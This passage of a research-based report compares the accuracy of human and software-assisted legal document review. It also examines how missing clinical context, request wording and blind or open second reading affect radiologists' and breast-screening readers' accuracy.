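Both halves of the table use the same team decisions but score them against different answer keys. Using the settled decisions as the key inflates the new teams' accuracy, because any decision they agreed on counts as correct. The original review is a doubtful standard too. If the settled decisions are right, the original lawyers found only 216 of the 955 responsive documents in the sample (23%), and more than half of the documents they marked as responsive weren't.

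The Justice Department nevertheless accepted that production. The 23% may be too harsh, because the original lawyers may have used a narrower definition of responsiveness. Roitblat and colleagues note that lawyers define it more or less broadly depending on the opponent, the risk of handing over a document and how much they know about the case so far. They also suspect fatigue played a part.

*Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (Barnett and Godjevac, 2011) uses data from a company that was trying to choose a review provider. Five providers and a law firm coded the same 28,209 documents. The results showed no clear winner, so the company added a second law firm's decisions, but these didn't identify the best provider either.

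The seven groups received much the same preparation, with about three hours of training on the subject, a written protocol, a coding manual and a binder of case materials. Each group ran its usual quality checks before handing in its work. The groups coded each email and its attachments as one unit, called a family, and Barnett and Godjevac compared the groups' decisions on 12,130 families.

The seven groups marked between 23% and 54% of the families as responsive. All seven agreed on 43% of the families, rejecting 34% and marking only 9% as responsive. Of the 7,960 families that at least one group marked as responsive, all seven marked just 1,063, or 13%.

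Different thresholds for marking a document responsive explain part of this disagreement. Even if all seven groups had ranked the documents identically, the gap between the groups that marked the fewest and the most documents responsive would have limited unanimous agreement to 69%. Disagreement about which documents were more responsive lowered it by another 26 percentage points.

Pairs of groups agreed on between 66% and 85% of the families. The published counts imply overlaps of about 32% to 75%, well above those in the Verizon study. That doesn't show these reviewers were better, because responsive documents were much more common in this collection.

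### Reviewers against software

To measure accuracy, someone must have the authority to decide which documents are responsive to a request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) to test search methods. In 2009, the conference's organisers took 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron, invented a lawsuit and wrote seven requests for documents. For each request, a senior lawyer called the topic authority defined what was responsive and approved detailed written guidelines.

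Law students or lawyers from review companies then coded a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Research teams competing to find the responsive documents in the full collection could appeal any coding decision they disagreed with, and the topic authority ruled on the appeals. Those rulings and the unappealed decisions formed the reference standard.

In their 2011 study, Grossman and Cormack used the samples to estimate how well the first reviewers would have done if they had read the whole collection. They compared this with the results of two teams that used technology-assisted review, in which people read a small part of a collection and software helps sort the rest. H5, a legal search company, wrote many narrow queries that each caught a few documents. A team from the University of Waterloo adapted a spam filter. People first searched for and coded about 12,500 documents across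 four requests. The program then ranked the remaining documents by how likely they were to be responsive, and people worked down the list, spending about three seconds on each document.

| Subject of the request | First reviewers | Their recall | Their precision | Recall with software | Precision with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 75.6% | 5.0% | 77.8% | 91.2% |
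| Deals under a certain accounting rule | Law students | 79.9% | 26.7% | 67.3% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | Review-company lawyers | 25.2% | 12.5% | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Review-company lawyers | 36.9% | 25.5% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| Football and gambling on it | Review-company lawyers | 79.0% | 89.0% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 31.7% | 76.7% | 84.7% |

The professional reviewers did well on documents about football, which are easy to recognise, and badly on those about financial forecasts. Other evidence suggests that the topic matters more than the reviewer. According to *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, Oard and Webber found agreement between assessors (kappa) of 0.31 to 0.59 in legal discovery, and agreement generally varied more between topics than between assessors.

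A small error rate is enough to produce the 5% precision on commodity deals. The results imply that about 2,500 documents in the entire collection were responsive to that request. Reviewers who found three-quarters of them and wrongly marked about 4% of everything else as responsive would have roughly 1,900 right documents and 36,000 wrong ones. In a real lawsuit, somebody would have to reread all of these documents or hand them to the other side.

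People on the software-assisted teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection. The teams' advantage in average precision was far too large to be chance, but their advantage in average recall was not statistically significant. Grossman and Cormack picked these two teams out of eleven because they seemed most likely to beat manual review. Cormack had been on the Waterloo team, and Grossman was the topic authority for the request H5 worked on, which was about destroying documents. Teams could consult the topic authority while they worked, although Grossman and Cormack argue that the first reviewers had more detailed guidance. The comparison shows that a good team with software can beat manual review, but it doesn't show that a typical one will.

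Roitblat and colleagues had found a smaller advantage for software when they ran two commercial programs on the Verizon documents. The programs agreed with the original lawyers on 83% and 84% of documents, compared with 76% and 72% for the new human teams. The programs found about the same share of the documents the lawyers had marked as responsive as the teams did, but they marked fewer documents that the lawyers had not. One program had learned partly from the new teams' settled decisions.

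In *Better Call GPT* (2024), Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues at the legal software company Onit compared several language models with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers, using senior lawyers' answers as the reference standard. The best models matched or beat the people at identifying legal issues in contracts, took seconds instead of hours and cost 99.97% less. But reviewing a contract is a different task from finding responsive emails in a huge collection, and the models tested are now far out of date.

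### Is relevance vague, or do reviewers make mistakes?

Reviewers might disagree because responsiveness has no sharp boundary, or because some of them make mistakes. A second reviewer can correct a mistake, but on a borderline document can only add another opinion.

Barnett and Godjevac favour the first explanation. They argue that documents range from clearly responsive to clearly unresponsive, but reviewers have to mark each one as either responsive or not. Training is supposed to teach everyone to draw the line in the same place, but each reviewer and each group draws it in a slightly different place.

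In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) reply that disagreement alone can't show that a question has no right answer. They gave eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges in the field, a page with 25 letter Ts and asked them to pick out, without a ruler, those that were taller than they were wide. They got nine different sets of answers, and some pairs of people agreed on only 12% of the letters. Yet the height and width of every T differed by more than 5%, so a ruler would have settled each case. The participants' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

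To find out which explanation fits legal documents, Grossman and Cormack reexamined the 2009 TREC data. For each request, they took up to 50 documents that the first reviewer had marked responsive and the topic authority had marked not responsive, and up to 50 where the reverse was true. One of the two researchers then read each document alongside the request and the guidelines, and labelled it clearly responsive, clearly not responsive or arguable. They expected most of the documents to be arguable, as they should be if vagueness caused most of the disagreement.

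When reviewers and the topic authority disagreed, the topic authority was judged clearly right in nearly 90% of cases, clearly wrong in about 5%, and neither in about 5%. In one of the reviewers' mistakes, a professional reviewer marked an email as not responsive to the request about destroying documents, even though the Enron employee who wrote it mentioned "shredding" until 11 a.m.

The 2012 study is good evidence that reviewers make many plain mistakes, but it probably understates how often the requests were vague. In their 2011 study, Grossman and Cormack had sorted 211 missed documents into three groups. They called 65% inarguable errors and 4% arguable. The request was vague about the other 31%. A reviewer could reasonably have left them out, but the topic authority, a senior lawyer who decided what the request meant, included them. For example, the topic authority counted automatic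 warnings that a mailbox was nearly full as responsive to the request about destroying documents, because the warnings told people to delete things. The 2012 study had no separate group for such documents, so it would count these warnings as clear errors.

The choice of documents may matter too. The study looked only at decisions that somebody had appealed, which Grossman and Cormack say favoured controversial documents. But teams have good reason to appeal obvious mistakes, and 89% of the appeals succeeded. The study also left out documents on which the topic authority had upheld the first reviewer, and these may have included more of the close calls.

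The topic authorities weren't entirely consistent either. Cormack had disagreed with Grossman's rulings, or found them arguable, on ten documents from the request about destroying documents. Grossman judged them again without seeing the earlier labels, and kept five rulings, reversed three and called two arguable. These were the most doubtful documents in that part of the study, so Grossman's usual error rate would be much lower.

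The lawyer Ralph Losey's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) cites a competing view from Webber, Chandar and Carterette, who held that relevance judgments are inherently fuzzy and that human error is only part of the explanation.

A later experiment tested whether one expert would make the same decisions twice. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration to decide which ones to publish. More than two years later, Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, had Christman review 2,798 of them again without seeing the earlier decisions. Christman reached a different decision on 901. The sample wasn't a simple random one, so Christman wouldn't necessarily change a third of all the decisions.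 But neither poor training nor a difference of opinion between two people can explain the changes. Some were presumably slips and others close calls.

By then Cormack and Grossman themselves called relevance "amorphous". They still assumed that each document either is or isn't relevant, but they treated a reviewer's decision as evidence of the answer, not the answer itself. So once a reviewer or program has an error rate as low as the reference standard's, testing it against that standard mostly measures how well it reproduces the standard's mistakes.

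### Would training or better instructions help?

Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, argues that the senior lawyer's idea of relevance is the one that counts in a lawsuit, because that lawyer has to certify the production to the court. On this view, a reviewer who departs from that idea has made an error, and the problem is how to explain it to the reviewers.

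Webber tested whether detailed written guidelines helped two students in their final year of high school code documents for the TREC request about destroying documents. The students coded some documents using only the one-sentence request and others using the topic authority's five pages of guidelines. With the guidelines, one student's kappa against the topic authority's standard rose from 0.45 to 0.56 and the other's fell from 0.71 to 0.64. Neither change was statistically significant. Webber suggests that the topic authority's idea of relevance may be impossible to put fully into writing, or that reviewers can't keep so many instructions in mind. The experiment covered only one request, one set of guidelines and two readers, so it can't rule out that better guidelines would help elsewhere.

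The professional reviewers' kappa on the same request was 0.32, lower than either student's. Webber took this as evidence against the belief that only people with legal training can do the work. The eDiscovery Daily Blog post *Review Attorneys, Are You Smarter than a High Schooler?*, from a company that sells review services, objected that two students are too few to support a conclusion and that real review teams get revised instructions as they work, often every day.

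The students and the professionals also read different sets of documents. About half of the students' documents were responsive, compared with about 3% of the professionals', and people tend to miss things more often when they are rare. The students' documents may have been fairly easy, although Webber presumed they were the harder ones because 80% of them came from appeals. Most successful appeals concerned documents that a professional had got wrong, and Grossman and Cormack judged 90% of the reversals on this request to be clear-cut.

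A fairer comparison, Wang's (2011) *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, gave a less dramatic result. Four law students and four library science students judged the same 400 documents using the same guidelines. Both groups averaged 65% recall. The law students correctly rejected 88% of the irrelevant documents and the library students 82%. Recall varied much more between individuals than between groups, ranging from 26% to 88% on single requests, and both extremes came from law students. Legal training seems to make little difference to first-level decisions about responsiveness, though a study with four people per group could easily miss a modest effect.

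Webber also had the two high school students review some of their documents again together. When they worked separately, their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was about 0.52. After the joint review, it rose to 0.99 for the documents they had first judged from the short request and 0.95 for those they had judged with the guidelines. Their kappas against the topic authority's standard all ended up between 0.67 and 0.69. The weaker student had improved, perhaps by adopting the other's view, but the stronger student was about as accurate as before.

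## What is lost when a worker sees only part of the case?

A worker who sees only part of a case may lack facts about it, may not know what question needs answering, and may not be able to tell which findings matter. These are all forms of context loss, meaning that the worker lacked information about the whole case that would have changed their judgment. Experiments in radiology show that missing facts cause some errors, and that radiologists who aren't given a specific question can leave out things they are able to see. The evidence about not knowing which findings matter is mostly indirect. Extra context can also do harm, because a radiologist who knows what a colleague suspects is more likely to see it.

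Radiology is a good field for studying this because researchers can withhold background information and then supply it. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, the oldest from 1963. In most, the same people read the same images twice, usually weeks or months apart, with more information on one occasion. Differences in the readers' skill or the scans' difficulty can't explain those results, though readers may have remembered some images. Most of the 20 studies favoured giving radiologists more information. But the studies were of middling quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9 on a checklist for bias, and their methods differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results.

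### Missing facts

One of the most useful facts for someone reading an X-ray is where the patient hurts. In *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs* (1992), Rickett, Finlay and Jagger showed five radiologists and two emergency doctors 50 sets of X-rays, 30 of which had subtle fractures. Each reader got the history and the exact site of the symptoms for half of the sets. Six months later they read all the X-rays again with the information swapped, so memory of the first session can't easily explain the result. According to Castillo and colleagues, accuracy was 72% without the exact site and 80% with it, and six of the seven readers improved.

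Other researchers have tried different kinds of information. Sarwar and colleagues gave radiologists a drawing that marked the sore spot on a patient's foot. Mullins and colleagues compared head scans whose requests mentioned a possible stroke with scans whose requests didn't. In the later *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (2022), Schön, Sinzig and colleagues had three radiologists look for tumours in CT scans of 84 patients, 64 of whom had cancer.

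| Study | Images | Information added | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickett and colleagues | 50 sets of limb X-rays | Exact site of the symptoms | 72% | 80% |
| Sarwar and colleagues | 226 foot X-rays | Drawing of where the foot hurt | 79% | 82% |
| Mullins and colleagues | 561 head CT scans | Mention of a possible stroke | 47% | 59% |
| Schön and colleagues | CT scans of 84 patients | The request, minus any suspected diagnosis | 77% | 87% |

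The two largest gains are the least certain. Mullins and colleagues compared different patients, and doctors may be more likely to write "stroke" on a request when the stroke is severe and easy to see. Schön and colleagues' radiologists always read the scans without the request first, so some of the improvement may come from reading them a second time. Most of the improvement came from a trainee with one year's CT experience, whose accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. The two senior radiologists improved by six or seven percentage points each, which could have been chance.

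Some studies found no benefit from clinical information. Cooperstein and colleagues had five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays with and without the patient's history, and they performed about as well either way. A Greifswald study by Storjohann and colleagues, which found no more errors in remote reports than in local ones, cites work by Millet and colleagues in which missing clinical information did not reduce the accuracy of abdominal CT.

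These results may differ because radiologists need the patient's history more for some images than for others. Mullins and colleagues found that radiologists reading MRI scans were right about 95% of the time whether or not a stroke was mentioned. By contrast, Hattori, Yokota and colleagues point out in *Reply to the Letter to the Editor* that enteritis, an inflammation of the bowel, has no distinctive marker and that doctors diagnose it from the patient's history and symptoms. A radiologist with no history would have little chance of naming it.

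Radiologists in these experiments usually got accurate information, but real requests are less reliable. In *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists* (Leslie, Jones and Goddard, 2000), two consultants each reported on scans from 50 consecutive patients before and after seeing the request. They changed 19 of their 100 reports. Leslie and colleagues could follow up 15 of the changes. Ten had made the report more accurate and five had made it less accurate. In three of those five cases, the request contained wrong information. A split of ten to five could easily be chance (sign test, p ≈ 0.30), so the study is only weak evidence that requests improve reports.

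Requests are often incomplete too. In *Integrity of clinical information in computerized order requisitions for diagnostic imaging* (Lacson, Laroya and colleagues, 2018), four radiologists compared 315 requests for spinal MRI and abdominal CT with the referring doctors' own notes. They judged 81% of the requests incomplete and 42% inconsistent with the notes. In 43% of cases, they thought the difference could have affected how a radiologist interpreted the scan. The 43% is their opinion, since nobody reread the scans to see if the reports would change. But the comparison shows that much of the missing information was already in the hospital's records and the doctor hadn't copied it into the request.

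Incomplete imaging requests are a problem at more than one hospital. In a British evaluation, *It's all in the history* (2018), only 67% of requests for CT, MRI and ultrasound included the relevant clinical history. In a Moroccan hospital, according to *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm*, 65% of requests didn't mention earlier imaging. A better form would fix only some of this, because a doctor who hasn't worked out what might be wrong has less to pass on. *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?*, a study of emergency CT requests, reports that the poorer requests tended to come from doctors whose reasoning about the case was also weaker.

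Sometimes the missing information is an earlier scan at another hospital. Angela Maguire, who was 84, had a CT scan at Queen Mary's Hospital in London on 31 March 2021, and an ambulance took her to Kingston Hospital the next day. Staff there couldn't open the first scan because the region had no shared system for images. They did another scan, which a radiologist only partially interpreted. She died on 8 April, and the doctors never confirmed that she had cancer.

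In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022), the coroner, Brown, concluded that access to the earlier images would not have saved the patient, but would have given the hospital a chance to offer palliative care and prepare her family. Brown also warned that the same lack of access could be fatal for another patient, and noted that a shared system was not expected for "several more years".

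### A missing question

A scan shows far more than readers would want in a report, so radiologists have to choose what to include. The question on the request strongly influences that choice.

The clearest example in Castillo and colleagues' review is a study by Aubin and colleagues of the vertebral arteries, which run up through the bones of the neck. A surgeon who operates from the front of the neck can injure one of these arteries, especially if it takes an unusual course. Aubin and colleagues gave six specialist radiologists 79 MRI scans of the neck, 39 of which showed an artery out of place. At first the requests described only the patients' symptoms, and none of the radiologists mentioned the arteries in any report. The radiologists then received the same scans with a request to comment on the arteries and a definition of what counted as abnormal. This time all six described the arteries.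 Three identified every abnormal one, and the other three missed one each.

The radiologists clearly had the skill and the images they needed, and only the request had changed. Hospitals should expect a smaller gain from better requests than this jump from 0% to 100%, because the new wording was close to an instruction. The experiment also didn't test whether the question made the radiologists less attentive to the rest of the scan.

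The effect appears in ordinary practice too. Cohen and Ellett, in *Quality of Communication* (2012), looked at reports on abdominal X-rays that doctors had ordered to check a feeding tube, whose tip should be in the stomach. When the request mentioned the tube, the report's conclusion gave the position of the tip in 134 of 141 cases (95%). When the request left it out, the conclusion gave the position in only 4 of 13 (31%). That second sample is small, and some of the other nine reports may have mentioned the tube in the longer description above the conclusion. Even so, these doctors usually didn't get the one fact they needed in the part of the report most likely to be read.

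Qureishi and colleagues tested one remedy, guidelines for requesting CT scans of the bone around the ear. After a hospital began using them, the share of reports that gave a diagnosis or ruled out an important complication rose from 52% to 94%. The better requests had both more facts and clearer questions, so the study can't separate their effects. But it had the highest quality score of any study in the review.

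A report that leaves something out is also hard to interpret. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) describes a survey in which half of the doctors who request scans thought that if a report didn't mention a feature, the radiologist might not have looked at it. A surgeon with one of Aubin and colleagues' first reports could not have known whether the arteries were normal or the radiologist had ignored them. Anyone who combines several people's work has the same problem, unless each person lists what they checked as well as what they found.

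### A missing sense of what matters

Even when a radiologist has accurate facts and a clear question, the scan may show six abnormalities, and as Brady notes, scans don't come with labels marking the most significant ones. A small lung nodule is more worrying in a patient who has been losing weight for months than in a healthy 30-year-old.

What a report should include also depends on the patient. Brady cites a 1995 survey in which McLoughlin and colleagues showed 100 doctors different styles of report. For a normal chest X-ray, the doctors liked the one word "normal" if the patient had no chest symptoms, but wanted a description of what the radiologist had seen if the patient had symptoms. The X-ray was normal in both cases, but the doctors' uncertainty about the patient was different.

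People who work together learn each other's concerns and habits of speech. Brady argues that almost any style of report can work if the doctor and the radiologist understand each other, but that this understanding takes experience and trust. With off-site reporting, the two may never have been in contact, and the doctor may miss a subtle point that the radiologist's wording was meant to convey. This could plausibly help explain why off-site readers did worse in the British audit, but nobody seems to have tested it separately. A test would be hard to run because anything that tells a radiologist what matters in a case also adds facts or suggests a question.

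A death in Sunderland in 2025 shows how the three losses can occur together. Anne Dyson had been under investigation for lung disease since 2021, and scans from October 2023 onwards showed a growth getting larger. A radiologist misinterpreted a CT scan in March 2024, so doctors didn't diagnose her lung cancer until November, when they could no longer treat it successfully. She died in February, aged 68. The coroner concluded that she died of natural causes contributed to by neglect (Place, 2025, *Anne Dyson*).

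Witnesses at the inquest said that radiologists receive information of varying quality and often have to piece together a medical history from earlier scans and reports. Requests tend to focus on one area of concern, and they don't list the patient's symptoms or identify which are new or have changed. Place was concerned that this could lead to confirmation bias, in which people see what they expect, or to satisfaction of search, in which they stop looking once they have found something. Either could leave part of a scan unexamined.

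That concern partly conflicts with Aubin and colleagues' result. A specific question gets an answer, but it may also narrow the search. A request therefore needs enough background for the radiologist to notice when the question is the wrong one. Place's report doesn't establish that a request with too little information caused the error. It also doesn't identify who read the scan, although Place sent a copy of the report to the teleradiology company 4 Ways as an interested party.

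Document reviewers can have the same difficulty. A review protocol may define which emails about a faulty pump are responsive, but it can't anticipate every remark that will turn out to matter. An engineer's complaint about a new supplier of rubber seals looks routine to a reviewer who doesn't know that a seal failed. The reviewer might correctly mark the email as responsive but leave it among thousands of others with the same tag. Law firms lost some protection against this when they stopped using their own associates for review, since those associates stayed on the case afterwards.

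### Emails, attachments and threads

Emails easily lose meaning when read alone because their writers rely on what the recipient already knows. Suppose the manager in the pump lawsuit writes, "Agreed, leave it out of the report." A reviewer who sees only this message has no sign that it concerns pumps and could reasonably mark it as not responsive. The engineer's previous message shows that "it" is a failed pressure test, which makes the reply one of the most important documents in the case.

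Privilege decisions depend even more on the surrounding messages. A table of pressure readings looks like an ordinary business record, but the covering email may show that the engineer prepared it because the company's lawyer asked for it. But if the table already existed, sending it to a lawyer doesn't normally make it privileged, even when the covering email is. So the reviewer has to read the email and the attachment together and decide on each separately. Later messages matter too, because they may show that somebody forwarded the lawyer's advice outside the company.

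Review companies know about this problem, and some keep threads or attachments together for that reason. Researchers who deliberately split up reasoning found a similar problem when people judged quotations without the surrounding text. The size of the loss in document review is unknown because nobody seems to have run the legal equivalent of the radiology experiments, in which the same reviewers would tag the same emails once in isolation and once in their threads.

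A disclosure by the bank Wells Fargo in 2017 shows what can happen when a reviewer doesn't know that part of the material is missing. Gary Sinderbrand, a former employee, was suing his brother, who still worked at the bank, and demanded emails from the bank as evidence. *Monkey See… Now, How NOT To Do* (2017), an article by the law firm Mintz, describes how an outside vendor searched four employees' mailboxes and the bank's outside lawyer reviewed the results. The lawyer then sent Sinderbrand's side a CD that also contained emails nobody had reviewed. Their attachments contained personal information on about 50,000 customers, including social security numbers and investment details.

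The lawyer said in a sworn statement that they had believed the set on screen was complete, but had "only reviewed the first thousand documents". The quotation comes from *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Order to Show Cause*, a court filing by Sinderbrand's lawyers, Zeisler, Sullivan and Liddle (2017). They had an obvious interest in blaming the other side, but ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Data Breach Was Blunder by Lawyer* (2017) quotes almost the same words from the statement. Mintz, however, puts the number of emails reviewed at around 2,500, and Zeisler and colleagues point out that the lawyer had earlier told the court of personally reviewing "each and every email" from the vendor.

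According to ABA Journal's *Lawyer's e-discovery error led to release of confidential info*, the review software was set to show only some of the documents. In a separate mistake, some documents the lawyer had marked for redaction went out unredacted because of a misunderstanding about what the vendor would do. The lawyer also admitted that some documents might have the wrong tags.

This lawyer knew the background to the dispute, which a distant contract reviewer might not, but didn't know how many documents were in the set. A radiologist who can't open an earlier scan knows that it is unavailable, and can phone the other hospital or write a more cautious report. The bank's lawyer had no reason to ask for the remaining documents. Comparing the number of documents reviewed with the number about to be sent would have exposed the problem, and Mintz recommends a final check that the batch contains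 only documents somebody has clearly reviewed.

Wells Fargo learned of the error two weeks after sending the CD, when Sinderbrand's lawyer in another case pointed it out. There was no confidentiality agreement, so the bank had to go to court to get the material back. Judges in New York and New Jersey barred further release and ordered Sinderbrand to delete his copies.

### When less context is better

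A patient's history can lead people reading X-rays to report abnormalities that aren't there. In an experiment that Castillo and colleagues include, Doubilet and Herman gave readers chest X-rays with eight subtle abnormalities. Readers found 38% of them when given an unrelated history and 84% when the history hinted at the abnormality. But they also reported nine abnormalities that didn't exist, all suggested by the history. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from readers trusting the hint, which was usually right in this experiment.

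Babcook and colleagues tested what happens when a patient's history is misleading. They chose 50 difficult chest X-rays of children, some normal and some showing bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. Four radiologists read each image with a history that suggested the disease and with one that didn't. The suggestive history made them report significantly more signs of disease in the normal images, but it made no significant difference in the images of children who were ill. False positives rose and overall performance fell slightly. Castillo and colleagues nevertheless list this study among those in which information improved accuracy, so their summary is a little too favourable.

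Knowing how a case turned out can have a similar influence. Diagnostic Imaging describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 40 chest images, then unknowingly reread them two weeks later with a note about the outcome. The note affected their interpretations. Experts who review a scan for a court also know the outcome, so they may find it hard to judge what a radiologist should have seen at the time.

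Bias is one reason to withhold context. Another is that even a perfectly rational radiologist can mislead a doctor if both use the same information. Suppose one in five patients who get a certain scan has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. This patient's symptoms multiply the odds by four, which makes them even. A shadow on the image then doubles them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A radiologist who knows the symptoms can correctly report that pneumonia is likely. But if the doctor assumes the report is based on the image alone and counts the symptoms a second time, the odds become 8 to 1, or 89%.

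The same thing happens when a second reader checks the first reader's work. If the second reader knows what the first concluded, their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. So how much context a reader should have depends on how the judgment will be used. If it is the final judgment on the scan, the reader needs all the relevant information. If somebody else will weigh it against other evidence, it helps for the reader to work without that evidence, or at least for everyone to know what the reader was told.

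One possible compromise is to have radiologists read the image first and see the history afterwards. Berbaum and colleagues tried this in 1994 with nine readers and 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Readers scored 0.675 with no history, 0.693 when they got it after viewing the image and 0.745 when they got it before. Only the history given beforehand made a significant difference. Readers probably used the history to decide where to look, so it helped little after they had viewed the image.

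Information that arrives late can still help. The consultants in Leslie and colleagues' study also saw the request after reading the scan, and they changed 19 reports. Those were CT scans, which are more complex than X-rays. The consultants may have been reinterpreting things they had already noticed, whereas Berbaum and colleagues measured whether readers detected an abnormality at all.

Another compromise is to pass on facts but hold back opinions. Schön and colleagues removed any suspected diagnosis from the requests they gave their radiologists, and the radiologists still found more tumours, with no increase in false alarms. Rickett and colleagues' readers also benefited from knowing where a limb hurt, which is a fact rather than a guess about the fracture. However, Berbaum and colleagues found in a 1988 study of chest X-rays that a tentative diagnosis helped readers detect complicated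 lesions, though not simple nodules. A hospital that hides the first doctor's suspicion from a second reader may therefore get a more independent opinion but miss a few more lesions.

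## How well does a second review catch the errors?

A second reading of every case catches most major errors, but it misses many and adds a few new ones. In the British audit of emergency abdominal scans, consultants who reviewed a provisional report corrected about two-thirds of the major errors. Checking a small sample costs far less, but it corrects almost none of the errors and is mainly useful for estimating how many there are. How well a second review works also depends heavily on whether the reviewer can see the first reviewer's answer, because people tend to go along with a judgment they have already seen.

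### Reading every scan again

In the British audit, on-site consultants wrote an addendum, or second report, for 1,256 patients. Howlett and colleagues compared both reports with the auditor's opinion.

| Major discrepancy with the auditor | Patients without laparotomy | Patients with laparotomy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither report | 583 | 573 | 1,156 |
| In the provisional report only | 19 | 45 | 64 |
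| In the addendum only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| In both, with the same answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| In both, with different answers | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 621 | 635 | 1,256 |

The consultants removed 64 major discrepancies and introduced five, which cut the major discrepancy rate from 7.6% to 2.9%. That is one fewer major discrepancy for roughly every 21 scans they reread. When Howlett and colleagues also counted minor discrepancies, the consultants had removed 147 and introduced 39, a much worse ratio.

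The second reader could see the first report, since an addendum is added to it. The audit asked only the auditors to look at the images without the report. Seeing the report saves time and gives the second reader specific claims to check, but it also makes it easy to repeat a mistake. Radiologists call such repetition alliterative error, a term that *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) traces to a 1967 monograph by Smith. For 31 patients, the provisional report and the addendum were both wrong, and 20 of those addenda repeated the original answer. Some of those abnormalities may have been hard enough for two radiologists to get wrong independently, so the audit can't show how many of the 20 mistakes came from copying.

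Some errors would remain no matter how many times the scans were reread. The first reader, the second reader and the auditor all agreed on 510 of the surgical patients, but the surgeon found something different in 39 of them (7.6%). In some of these patients, the disease may have changed between the scan and the operation. In others, the scan may not have shown the problem clearly enough for anyone to see it.

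Routine rereading of every scan would probably achieve less per scan than the addenda did, because the provisional reports that received an addendum had a major discrepancy rate of 7.6%, compared with 3.0% for the rest. The gap may exist because hospitals mostly reread the work of trainees and off-site readers, and because consultants who agree with a report often don't write one. The auditor was a colleague of the consultant who wrote the addendum, and may have shared that consultant's habits.

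*Improving the quality and safety of radiology reporting* (Connor, Graham and colleagues, 2023) describes how 17 consultants in one British department reread each other's weekend CT scans over five years. They found significant discrepancies in 1.2% of the 2,951 scans they reread.

A cheaper option is for trainees to ask a consultant about a scan before they issue the report. Howlett and colleagues found little evidence that trainees who did this had fewer discrepancies. The conversations may still have helped, because trainees presumably asked about the harder scans, and some conversations may have gone unrecorded.

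Hospitals were less likely to routinely review reports from off-site readers than reports from trainees, even though off-site readers had the highest error rate in the audit. Only 16 of the 38 departments that used off-site readers routinely reviewed their reports. Of the 61 departments where trainees read scans on call, at least 48 reviewed the trainees' reports by the next working day. Reviewing a report doesn't always help the patient, since some corrections arrived after the operation.

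### Two readers who can't see each other's answers

Researchers have studied second reading most thoroughly in breast screening, where European programmes normally use two readers for every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In Britain, each reader in turn decides whether to recall the woman for more tests or return her to routine screening. If they agree, their decision usually stands; otherwise the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel decides. According to the English *Arbitration guidance*, some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers saw an abnormality.

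A centre can make the second reading blind. In England, the software then replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". The second reader could still find the opinion in the paper notes, but rarely has time to look.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what a second reader adds when they can't see the first reader's decision. Across 99,013 screening examinations, the first reader recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. So the second reader found 13% more cancers, but also recalled 530 more women who did not have cancer.

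Arbitration can remove many of those needless recalls. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Compared with single reading, double reading with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women. A single reader couldn't achieve both just by recalling women more or less readily, because cancers found and women recalled would rise or fall together.

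The second reader alone spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers in that study. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that these cancers tended to be smaller and lower-grade than the others. The second reading may have caught dangerous cancers early, but it may also have caught some that would never have caused harm.

To find out whether blinding itself matters, Cooper and colleagues compared blind and open second readings for 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, all of which used arbitration. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time in open reading and 69.8% in blind reading. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so about 2.3% of the time either way. That makes sense because readers clear nearly everyone, so the second reader learns little from seeing that a colleague has cleared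 a woman.

When a second reader copies a needless recall, the case never reaches the arbiter, who might have overturned it. In the English data, 22.1% of the women recalled after blind reading had cancer, compared with 20.6% after open reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was about the same with blind reading (82.4%) and open reading (82.6%). The centres chose their own method, and even first readers, who had no earlier opinion to copy, recalled fewer women where the second reading was blind. Part of the difference between the methods therefore probably comes from the centres themselves.

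Blinding had a larger effect in a Dutch programme that Cooper and colleagues describe. Sensitivity was 75.5% with open reading and 83.1% with blind reading, and the recall rate rose from 2.9% to 3.3%. The programme switched between the two methods every month, so differences between centres can't easily explain the gap. Blinding reveals more disagreements, and the benefit depends on how a programme handles them. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed and found more cancers, while English arbiters dismissed many of the doubtful recalls.

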